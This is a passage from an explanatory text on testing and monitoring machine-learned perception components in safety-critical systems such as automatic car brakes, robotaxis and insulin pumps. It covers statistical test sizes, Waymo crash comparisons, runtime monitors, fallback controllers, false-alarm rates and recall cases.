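The method works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Tools that highlight which parts of an image influenced the score can suggest other shortcuts. The National Academies compare these tools to debuggers for data and note that they take a lot of work and do not yet scale.

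Engineers can also use an optimisation program to search for the tiny pixel changes that cause the largest error. The National Academies report that even the best image classifiers correctly classify little more than 70% of images on RobustBench, a public benchmark for deliberate attacks. Mathematical proofs cannot yet replace these tests, because the National Academies place the leading methods orders of magnitude behind current perception models. A simple limit on pixel changes also cannot describe a change in the weather.

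### Testing the real computer

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the brake's actual computer to a simulator, which supplies the camera signal and receives the braking commands. This can reveal failures that a simulation on an office computer would miss. Suppose the learned component needs 60 milliseconds per image on the office computer but 180 milliseconds on the car's computer when the latter is hot. The car's computer can then process only every second image, and each result arrives 120 milliseconds later than planned. At 50 km/h, the delay alone adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance.

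An hour of simulated driving takes an hour because the real computer runs at its normal speed. Engineers therefore reserve these tests for scenarios they have already selected with faster methods, and for faults they can inject, such as a frozen image or a loose connector.

### How many encounters without a miss are enough

To estimate a failure rate, engineers need encounters that they have not chosen for their difficulty. The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. If the component misses a share p of all encounters and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a component exactly at the limit would rarely pass:

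(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A result that meets this condition supports the limit with 95% confidence, which means that a component at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the component has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Working back from a tolerable collision rate gave three limits earlier, and each needs a test of a different size:

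| Component | Limit | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in a car with a driver | 1 in 400 | 1,200 |
| Aircraft sign detector | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Brake in a self-driving car | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The self-driving car has 0.1 encounters an hour, so 300,000 encounters take 3 million hours. A hundred test cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. Testing the limit for the car with a driver takes only 1,200 encounters, but they have to be of the kind that drivers also handle badly. Such encounters occur once in a million kilometres, so the maker would have to stage them or find them in recordings, and then show that they resemble the real ones.

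If the component misses once, the engineers need 474,000 encounters instead of 300,000, because the chance of seeing at most one miss falls to 5% when n is about 4.7/p. With two misses they need 630,000, and with ten about 1.7 million. They have to decide in advance how many misses to allow, because if they extend the test after every miss until the total looks good enough, a bad component has more than a 5% chance of passing.

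Good components often fail these tests too. A component that misses 1 encounter in 200,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 encounters without a miss. If its miss rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is still only 74%. A maker that wants to be 95% sure of passing needs a component with a miss rate almost 60 times lower than the limit, or a longer test that allows some misses.

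The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent. If the cars drive the same few streets every day, many of the encounters involve the same crossing, lighting and commuters, so 300,000 of them provide less evidence than 300,000 independent encounters would.

### The classic limits

Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for a single failure.

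They then examine whether programmers could predict a program's reliability without testing it for long. Programmers normally correct each fault they find, and the time between failures grows. If it grows in a regular pattern, they might extend that pattern to predict the reliability of the corrected program. In data from one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. On the fitted curve, each correction reduced the rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

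At ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement permits about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The curve reaches this level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. For six programs, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the pattern continues far beyond the data. That assumption is even less reliable for a learned component, because retraining to correct one error can cause others.

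The paper also rejects running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and experiments cannot confirm this at such low rates. The same problem applies to a camera and a radar that are each meant to work when the other fails.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its strictest integrity level. But another part of the standard states that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

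For cars, the best-known calculation is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), from the RAND research institute. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Using the 50% confidence that the car industry sometimes accepts for components would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

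To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths, since (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The number of deaths needed does not depend on how safe the cars are, so safer cars would have to drive further for an equally precise estimate. Injuries are much more common, and Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles could be enough for them.

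*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, and it matters little at 96 deaths, where the approximation is good. Exact limits are better for numbers of deaths between these two cases. The calculation used for the brake gives a requirement of 275 million miles with no deaths, 435 million with one and 1.6 billion with ten.

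Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. The self-driving car's brake is partly like this, because the car meets a pedestrian once in ten hours and each encounter lasts a few seconds. If simulating an encounter takes five seconds, one computer can run 300,000 of them in 17 days instead of 3 million hours. The simulation can replace the driving only if the simulated pedestrians look and behave like real ones and appear in the same proportions. Butler and Finelli add that someone also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test.

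### What robotaxi mileage shows

Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

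| Crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages. A count of 3 is small, but a count that low would be rare if the true average were above 9. If the human figure is right, the reduction in serious crashes is therefore probably at least 85%.

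The human crash rate needs several adjustments. People do not report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method in a peer-reviewed journal, though Waymo's own researchers developed it.

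The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides an independent check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that makers of automated cars sent to the regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents left 736 crashes. Many were trivial, so they read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% met this standard or might have.

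Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Deciding which crashes to count is subjective, but if Teoh and colleagues had counted twice as many of Waymo's, its rate would still have been 36% lower. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

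The results vary by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction in all reportable crashes, while Waymo found a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two figures also cover different years and use different benchmarks. IIHS used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

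When one sample is much larger than the other, nearly all the uncertainty in a comparison comes from the smaller one. Waymo shows that its confidence limits barely change once the human sample exceeds 100 million miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) therefore makes a statistical mistake when it concludes that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is marginal beside the 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

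How strongly a crash-free record supports a safety claim depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would achieve this 30% of the time (e⁻¹·²), so the result is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no such crashes in 67 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 10, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain that difference.

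Deaths are still too rare to support a conclusion. Waymo's total mileage is just below Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths and uses the average death rate for all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to the end of 2024, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

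The choice of comparison also limits what can be concluded from the data. Critics cited by Infobae argue that the average for human drivers includes distracted people and old cars, so the difference may largely reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on traffic as it is now. That comparison is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it gives a careful driver with a new car less reason to conclude that a robotaxi would be safer.

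An average can also hide a scenario in which the system performs poorly. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Seven crashes that injured pedestrians are too few to compare the risk to children with the risk to adults.

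The results for Waymo also don't apply to other machines. According to IIHS, no other company publishes enough mileage for such a comparison, and Waymo's cars have expensive sensors that the camera-based brake lacks. The results also don't measure how often Waymo's learned components make errors, since the rest of the system may have compensated for many of them.

Crash statistics came too late to justify Waymo's first driverless trips. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020. Even if no one had been injured, that distance could only have ruled out a rate above 1 injury crash per 25,000 miles, while American drivers have about 1 reported injury per 1.3 million miles. Waymo does not treat its crash statistics as proof that its cars are safe enough, and makes that claim in a separate safety case before each release.

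### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a low failure rate with fewer tests. Engineers deliberately run difficult encounters more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. Each failure gets a weight:

weight = frequency of the encounter on the road / frequency of the encounter in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights, divided by the number of tests. The table of staged demands used the same principle, with one weight per scenario. In a simulator, engineers can calculate a separate weight for every combination of speed, distance and light.

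Suppose 1 in 1,000 real encounters is difficult, but half of the 10,000 encounters in a simulation are difficult. Each difficult encounter then has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 1/500, and each easy one has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. A miss adds the encounter's weight divided by 10,000 to the estimated rate. That is 1 in 5 million for a difficult encounter and about 1 in 5,000 for an easy one, which is 20 times the self-driving car's limit.

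The method therefore reduces the number of tests only if engineers know where the failures are. If they could assume that the component never misses a pedestrian in an easy encounter, the overall limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow it to miss 1 in 100 difficult ones, and 300 difficult encounters without a miss would be enough. Without this assumption, they must also show that misses in easy encounters are rarer than 1 in 100,000, which again takes about 300,000 tests.

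A search in simulation can show which features lead to failures, but it may miss a kind of encounter that nobody included in the simulator. The weights, which represent how often each kind of encounter occurs, are also estimates. If difficult encounters are twice as common on the road as the engineers think, they contribute twice as much to the failure rate as estimated. Recordings from ordinary driving are the best source for these frequencies, and experts can point out features that the recordings do not capture, such as a school holiday.

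### Starting from earlier confidence

Another reply to Kalra and Paddock is that developers know more about a car than its mileage before they put it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, describes work on how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have from their precautions. Bayesian inference combines that earlier confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify for a new machine.

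Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineers state only how confident they are that the miss rate is at most some low value a. The method then makes the least favourable assumptions compatible with this statement. If the engineers are right, the miss rate is exactly a, and if they are wrong, it is just above the limit b, where a bad component has the best chance of passing. After n encounters without a miss, their confidence that the component meets the limit is at least

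θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is their confidence before the test. For the self-driving car, b is 1 in 100,000. Suppose a is 1 in a million and the engineers want to reach 95%:

| Confidence before the test | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 70% | 233,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

Strong earlier evidence can thus reduce the test to just over a quarter of the 300,000 encounters in the ordinary calculation. Weak evidence makes the test longer than the ordinary one, because the method is used to establish the probability that the component is good enough. That is harder than limiting how often a bad component would pass, which is all the ordinary test does.

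The result depends heavily on θ, which has to be estimated from development quality, earlier versions and expert judgement. Experts are often overconfident, as Cooke's test questions showed. If engineers set θ at 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, they will report 95% confidence after 83,000 encounters without a miss, when they can justify only 68%. The researcher on the mailing list accepts this dependence and concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

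Engineers can make the starting value less arbitrary by agreeing on it before the test and recording their reasons. They can also report how the conclusion changes with lower values. If the conclusion holds only for starting values of 90% or more, the argument for release depends mainly on the earlier evidence, and reviewers should examine that evidence first.

### What makes a test result invalid

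A large test can still give a wrong answer if the test data overlap with the training data. Suppose each recorded encounter supplies ten nearly identical images, and a program randomly assigns 80% of all images to training and 20% to testing. Almost every test image then has a near copy in the training set, because the chance that the other nine images from its encounter all land in the test set too is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. The component can recognise a pedestrian it has seen in training, so its score is weak evidence of how well it recognises new ones. Engineers should therefore assign all images from an encounter to a single set, and preferably all images from the same street or day.

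An unrepresentative sample causes a different error. Suppose the camera crew stops work at 8 p.m., but 10% of demands on the brake occur later. If the component misses 5% of those and 0.56% of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 1%, but the test shows 0.56%. Recording ten times as many encounters before 8 p.m. would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 1%. The National Academies point out that with unfamiliar objects, nobody can check before release whether the sample is representative.

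Using the same test set repeatedly also gives results that are too favourable. Suppose developers train 20 versions of the component, all of which miss 1% of encounters, and test each on the same 1,000 encounters. Each version would miss 10 on average, but some will miss fewer by luck. If the versions' misses are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one version will miss 5 or fewer. The developers would choose that version and report a miss rate of 0.5% or less, at most half the true rate. They can avoid this by using one set of data to choose a version and then testing it once on another.

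Developers also need a new test after they correct the failures found in an earlier one. If they retrain the component on the 280 pedestrians it missed in the staged demands, it may detect all of them the next time. That result would show that the retraining worked on those examples, but the developers would need new ones to estimate the miss rate.

Software updates are the hardest practical problem because, strictly, a test result applies only to the version tested. Butler and Finelli's argument about corrected programs applies to every update. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles. If it changed the software every two months, each version would drive only about 35 million miles, and the published total would combine the records of many versions.

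Engineers need not discard all earlier evidence after a small change. If an update changes only the sound of a warning, the old detection results still hold. After retraining, though, almost anything about the component's behaviour could have changed. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and examine every case where the results differ. This reveals new errors much faster than measuring both failure rates separately, but only in situations that the recordings contain. The mailing-list post mentions later research that extends the Bayesian approach to changes in a car or its use.

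### A separate team for the test data

The National Academies recommend that the verification and validation team write its own data requirements and have a separate group collect the data. The main reason is the same as for using two teams in hazard analysis. If the brake's developers forgot to include wheelchair users in the training data, they will probably leave them out of the test set too, and the component will pass.

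Separation also keeps developers from seeing the test images, so they cannot train on them, choose a version by its score on them, or remove a difficult encounter because it looks like a labeling mistake. The test team can record every use of its data and replace the test set when developers have learned too much about it.

The test team, like a second hazard-analysis team, should have its own experts and sources, in this case separate recordings, routes and annotator instructions. This separation adds less cost for the brake in a car with a driver, which needs 1,200 suitable encounters, than for the self-driving car, which needs 300,000. No team can collect 300,000 before release, so some of the evidence has to come from self-driving cars in service.

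## Monitoring the component and the fleet

Makers can monitor a learned component in service both within each machine and across the fleet. A runtime monitor in the machine triggers a safe response when the component becomes unreliable. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres a second, so the brake's monitor has to act within a few tenths of a second. In field monitoring, which takes days or months, the maker collects and studies data from all the machines it has sold. This can lead to a software repair, a new requirement or a recall.

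### What a runtime monitor checks

The simplest monitors check whether a component's outputs are physically possible. Suppose the brake's component also estimates distance, and places a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in one image and 35 metres ahead in the next, a tenth of a second later. The pedestrian would have had to move at 150 m/s, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. This check takes only a few lines of code, which engineers can verify completely. But it misses errors that are physically possible, such as reporting an empty road when a woman in a dark coat is standing there.

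A novelty detector flags unfamiliar input, typically by comparing the network's internal representation of a new image with those of the training images and raising an alarm if the new one is too different. The National Academies recommend a separate novelty detector for each learned component, but explain that it will miss some unfamiliar input because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. For example, a person on an electric scooter has roughly the outline of a pedestrian, so if the network has learned only outlines, the detector may not flag the rider, even though the rider moves five times as fast.

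The component can also output an estimate of its uncertainty, and engineers can check its calibration as they would an expert's. Suppose it gives 1,000 images a 90% chance of containing a pedestrian, but only 700 do. Engineers can correct the 90% to 70%. The National Academies note that calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the conditions in which the component will be used. If engineers calibrated it in clear weather, and only 40% of the images it rates at 90% in fog contain a pedestrian, the corrected figure of 70% is still far too high.

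Calibrated uncertainty allows a more gradual response than stopping. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

Another monitor checks whether the machine is still within its operational design domain. Engineers collect examples of every way they can think of that the machine could leave the domain, then train a classifier on these and on examples from inside it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives the boundary from a hazard analysis. For a self-parking car, the analysis starts with a collision with a pedestrian, uses a fault tree to find conditions that contribute to it, and divides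 each condition into measurable ranges. Fog has five classes, the densest with visibility below 60 metres. While the car drives, a probabilistic model combines the measured conditions with uncertainty about the network and its data into a confidence score.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used a program to refine the boundaries through simulated drives, but the published rules contradict each other. At 60 km/h in dry weather, with the same light and visibility, one rule puts the car inside the domain and another puts it outside. An engineer would have to resolve the contradiction before a monitor could use the rules.

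### A simple controller as the fallback

A monitor needs a fallback to switch to. In one common design, a learned controller drives the machine most of the time, and a much simpler controller that engineers can verify takes over when the monitor detects danger. The switch must happen while the simpler controller can still keep the machine safe.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 120 km/h, and the simple controller can only brake in a straight line at 8 m/s². Stopping takes 69 metres, and a switching delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 7, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller at least 76 metres before the obstacle. Until then, the learned controller can take any action that keeps the simple controller's path clear. Engineers can therefore prove that the car will stop in time without examining the network's parameters.

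The proof assumes that the car has detected the obstacle. This design therefore protects much better against a learned controller that steers badly than against a learned detector that misses the obstacle.

### Can a monitor make an imperfect model safe?

The argument for relying on monitors runs as follows:

1. The monitor detects the model's dangerous errors.
2. It detects them early enough for the machine to respond.
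3. It does not fail in the same situations as the model.
4. The machine has a safe fallback.
5. So the machine is safe even though the model makes errors.

If the learned component of a self-driving car fails to report a stationary lorry on a motorway, a check for impossible movements will not detect the failure, because there is no reported object to check. A separate radar might detect the lorry at 100 metres. At 120 km/h, the car would then have 24 metres, or 0.7 seconds, before it must brake to avoid hitting the lorry.

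Radar works when low sun blinds the camera, so it satisfies the third premise better than a second network using the same images. But many car radars filter out stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges, and these radars would miss the lorry too.

The fallback is the hardest part on a motorway. A car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. To reach the hard shoulder, it has to locate the shoulder and check that it is free, which may require the component that has just failed. If the car prompts a passenger to take over and the passenger needs ten seconds, it travels 333 metres at 120 km/h before the passenger has control.

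Waymo's recalls show that detection and response can fail separately. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes robotaxis that could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down but not stop. According to its correspondence with NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim remedy. Safety measures can also conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter motorway construction zones at speed because they either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

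California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after several such incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide and was still developing a remedy for cars entering closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

An insulin pump has more time. An automated pump typically measures glucose under the skin every five minutes and adjusts the dose for a person with diabetes. Suppose a learned component chooses the dose, one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 3 mmol/L, and glucose should stay above 4. A simple monitor could then limit the insulin active in the body, outside meals, to

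(glucose − 4) / 3 units

At a glucose level of 7, the limit is 1 unit. If the component requests 5, the monitor reduces the dose before the pump delivers it, because insulin acts for hours and the pump cannot remove it once delivered.

But if the sensor reads 13 when the true level is 7, the monitor allows 3 units of insulin, enough to lower glucose by 9 and cause a dangerous low. The monitor and the component fail together because they use the same sensor. A finger-prick test would be independent, but patients can't do 288 of them a day.

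Which fallback is safe for the pump also depends on the error and on how long the fallback lasts. Stopping insulin for an hour protects someone whose glucose is falling, but if their body makes no insulin, stopping it for many hours can cause a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. A fixed background dose set by a doctor, with an alarm to alert the user, is often a better fallback than switching the pump off.

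The argument for both machines is weaker when the model and its monitor fail in the same cases. If a monitor independently catches 95% of the brake's misses, the miss rate falls from 1 pedestrian in 100 to 1 in 2,000. But if half the misses involve dark clothing, and the monitor uses the same camera and catches none of those but still 95% of the rest, then 52.5% of the misses remain, or about 1 pedestrian in 190. The argument therefore supports a claim about particular errors, such as excessive doses with a working sensor, not about the model as a whole.

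### Why most alarms can be false

Errors are rare, so a monitor has the same problem as the software that looked for terrorists, and most of its alarms can be false. The share of alarms that are real is

e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of errors the monitor catches, and f is the share of correct outputs that trigger a false alarm.

Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is wrong, and the monitor catches 95% of errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct outputs. Among 1 million outputs, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 wrong ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 correct ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1 in 106, are real.

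Catching more errors hardly changes this. Reducing false alarms does:

| Errors caught | False alarms on correct outputs | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1 in 106 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 1 in 2 |

The first monitor would raise an alarm about every ten seconds in a motorway car that produces ten outputs a second. In the pump, which gives 288 doses a day, it would raise about three alarms a day, but only one every five weeks would be real. The user might well mute the alarms before a real one occurs.

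To filter out false alarms, engineers can require an alarm in three successive images before the car reacts. But false alarms cluster, as misses do, because a reflection on a wet road can last several seconds. Waiting for the third image also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 7 metres.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response they trigger. A car can consult its radar every ten seconds with no ill effect, and occasionally lifting off the accelerator does little harm, but the car cannot brake hard that often. Engineers can therefore use a sensitive monitor to trigger mild responses and a stricter one to trigger emergency braking.

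### An assumption that nobody can check before release

Engineers can measure the 95% figure only on errors they have already collected. The National Academies point out that this leads to a paradox for novelty detectors. Engineers who collect unfamiliar inputs will usually want to train the component on them, after which the inputs are no longer unfamiliar.

Engineers can estimate a novelty detector's error rate by setting aside some unfamiliar inputs for testing. They can also vary the number of unfamiliar inputs used in training, plot how the detector improves, and extrapolate its error rate. Both estimates assume that the known novelties are representative of those the machine will encounter, which nobody can check before deployment. The National Academies find the same problem with detectors of the operational design domain, although these are easier to evaluate.

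The effect can be large. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of errors of the kinds in its test set but only 20% of errors of other kinds, and half the errors on the road are of other kinds. It then catches 57.5% of all errors, and the car has 42.5 undetected errors per million outputs instead of 5. The tests before release would not have revealed this.

### Safety performance indicators and shadow mode

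Field monitoring can reveal such mistaken assumptions. A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a limit, chosen so that exceeding the limit casts doubt on a specific safety claim. For example, the brake's maker has assumed that the fleet will make 250 needless stops a year, or about five a week.

The maker could investigate any week with 12 or more needless stops. If the assumption is right, such a week occurs by chance about once in five years. If an update doubles the true rate, such a week occurs after about four weeks on average. Detecting the change from collisions would take much longer, because needless stops cause only five collisions a year, and a doubling of so small a number would be hard to distinguish from chance.

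Missed pedestrians are harder to count because the brake leaves no record when the component detects nothing. The maker can look for them by recording every time the driver brakes hard while the component's score stays low. Most of these events will involve cars, dogs or red lights, but some will involve pedestrians that the component missed.

In shadow mode, a component runs in the car on real sensor data, but its outputs do not reach the actuators. The maker can install a new version this way and compare its outputs with those of the current version and with the driver's behaviour. The 100,000 cars meet 2.5 million pedestrians a year, so they would supply in about six weeks the 300,000 encounters needed to test the self-driving version, while a hundred test cars would take years.

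The six weeks cover only the driving, and someone still has to establish which encounters took place and whether the component was right. If the recording system uses the component to find pedestrians, it will leave out the ones the component missed. Lidar on some of the cars, or annotators who examine random recordings, can provide an independent count.

Shadow mode also cannot test the feedback loop. The component does not apply the brakes in shadow mode, so it never tips the car's nose down, and its record would not reveal that the brake releases early.

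### Updating beliefs situation by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating the failure rate separately for each situation, because a good average can hide poor performance in some situations, and updating the estimates with data from shadow mode or ordinary use. They divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, and assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each combination.

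After r correct results and s failures in a situation, the method estimates the chance of a correct result as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and assigns an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2). With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The 50% is a neutral starting value, which engineers can replace with their own.

A car may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to rain and 20% to dry weather when a failure occurs, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. The method also combines the estimates for each situation into one for the whole domain, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

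Herd and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 simulated cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. This mainly confirms the arithmetic, because the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions. They then evaluated an object detector on labelled images from a public collection of driving scenes:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
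|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog is not visible in the pooled figure. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, they obtained the same overall detection rate of 65%, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined figure includes the added uncertainty from situations with little data.

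The paper presents the fog result as a reason to collect more data or restrict driving in such conditions. If the 22 cases are independent, they are already strong evidence that the detector finds fewer than 65% of people in fog, because a detector with that rate would almost never find only 5 of 22. But several of these people may appear in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker. The method treats every person as an independent trial, and counts a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as one directly in front of the car.

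The starting value matters little. Changing it from 10% to 90% moves the fog estimate only from 22% to 28% and barely changes the clear-day estimate. Misidentifying the situation matters much more. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other situations and concluded that this blurs the differences between situations without producing false precision. Their own formulas suggest that it does produce false precision in rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 cases, are recorded as fog, the fog estimate doubles to 51% and its uncertainty falls by more than half. At 10%, the estimate reaches 63%, with an uncertainty of 0.004. A car that always assigns fog a 1% chance on clear days would cause the same error through the fractional updates.

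The method also gives old data the same weight as new data. Suppose the brake's component detects 20,000 children without a miss, and then an update makes it miss 5 of the next 1,000. The pooled miss rate is 1 in 4,200, although the new version misses 1 in 200. The maker has to discount or separate the old data after an update.

The number of situations also grows quickly. If 300,000 encounters were spread evenly across the 28,800 test scenarios described for the brake, each scenario would have about ten, but in practice many would have none. Domain experts can help choose the few distinctions that matter, but the method cannot reveal a distinction that nobody included.

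### How experts interpret alarms and near misses

A large fleet can produce more alarms than anyone can review. If cars fitted with the brake flag 2,000 events a week and an expert needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 167 hours. The maker can sort events automatically by speed, distance and similarity to known cases, and send experts the most serious and the least familiar. Experts should also see a random sample of the rest, because the sorting program may misjudge the same situations as the component.

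Domain experts can often tell why an alarm occurred. A diabetes nurse who sees a sudden low reading at 3 a.m., followed by a quick recovery, may suspect that the patient was lying on the sensor, while an engineer might record the same event as a correct warning.

A near miss also needs interpretation, because either the design or luck may have prevented an injury. If a recording shows a pedestrian stepping back as the car approaches, a driving instructor can judge whether she was waiting for it to pass or jumped out of its way. If she jumped, the maker should count the event as a failure of the brake even though no one was hurt.

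Two questions about the same incident can lead to different conclusions, even when the facts are largely agreed. In the crash mentioned earlier, a Waymo car injured a child near her school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, after she ran into the street from behind a double-parked car. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining other questions, including whether the car's behaviour was suitable for a school zone at drop-off time.

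By a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, the same braking would have stopped a car approaching at 15 mph before it reached her. A crossing guard or driving instructor would probably ask about the approach speed first, because children, parents and double-parked cars are normal outside a school in the morning.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may cross the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

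Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature caused no such behaviour until a release on 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Each function had seemed reasonable, but together they created a hazard, because the software sometimes concluded that the waiting car was blocking the bus and moved the car off to clear the way.

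| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the new software |
| 22 September | First known event, found through Waymo's field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising number of events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
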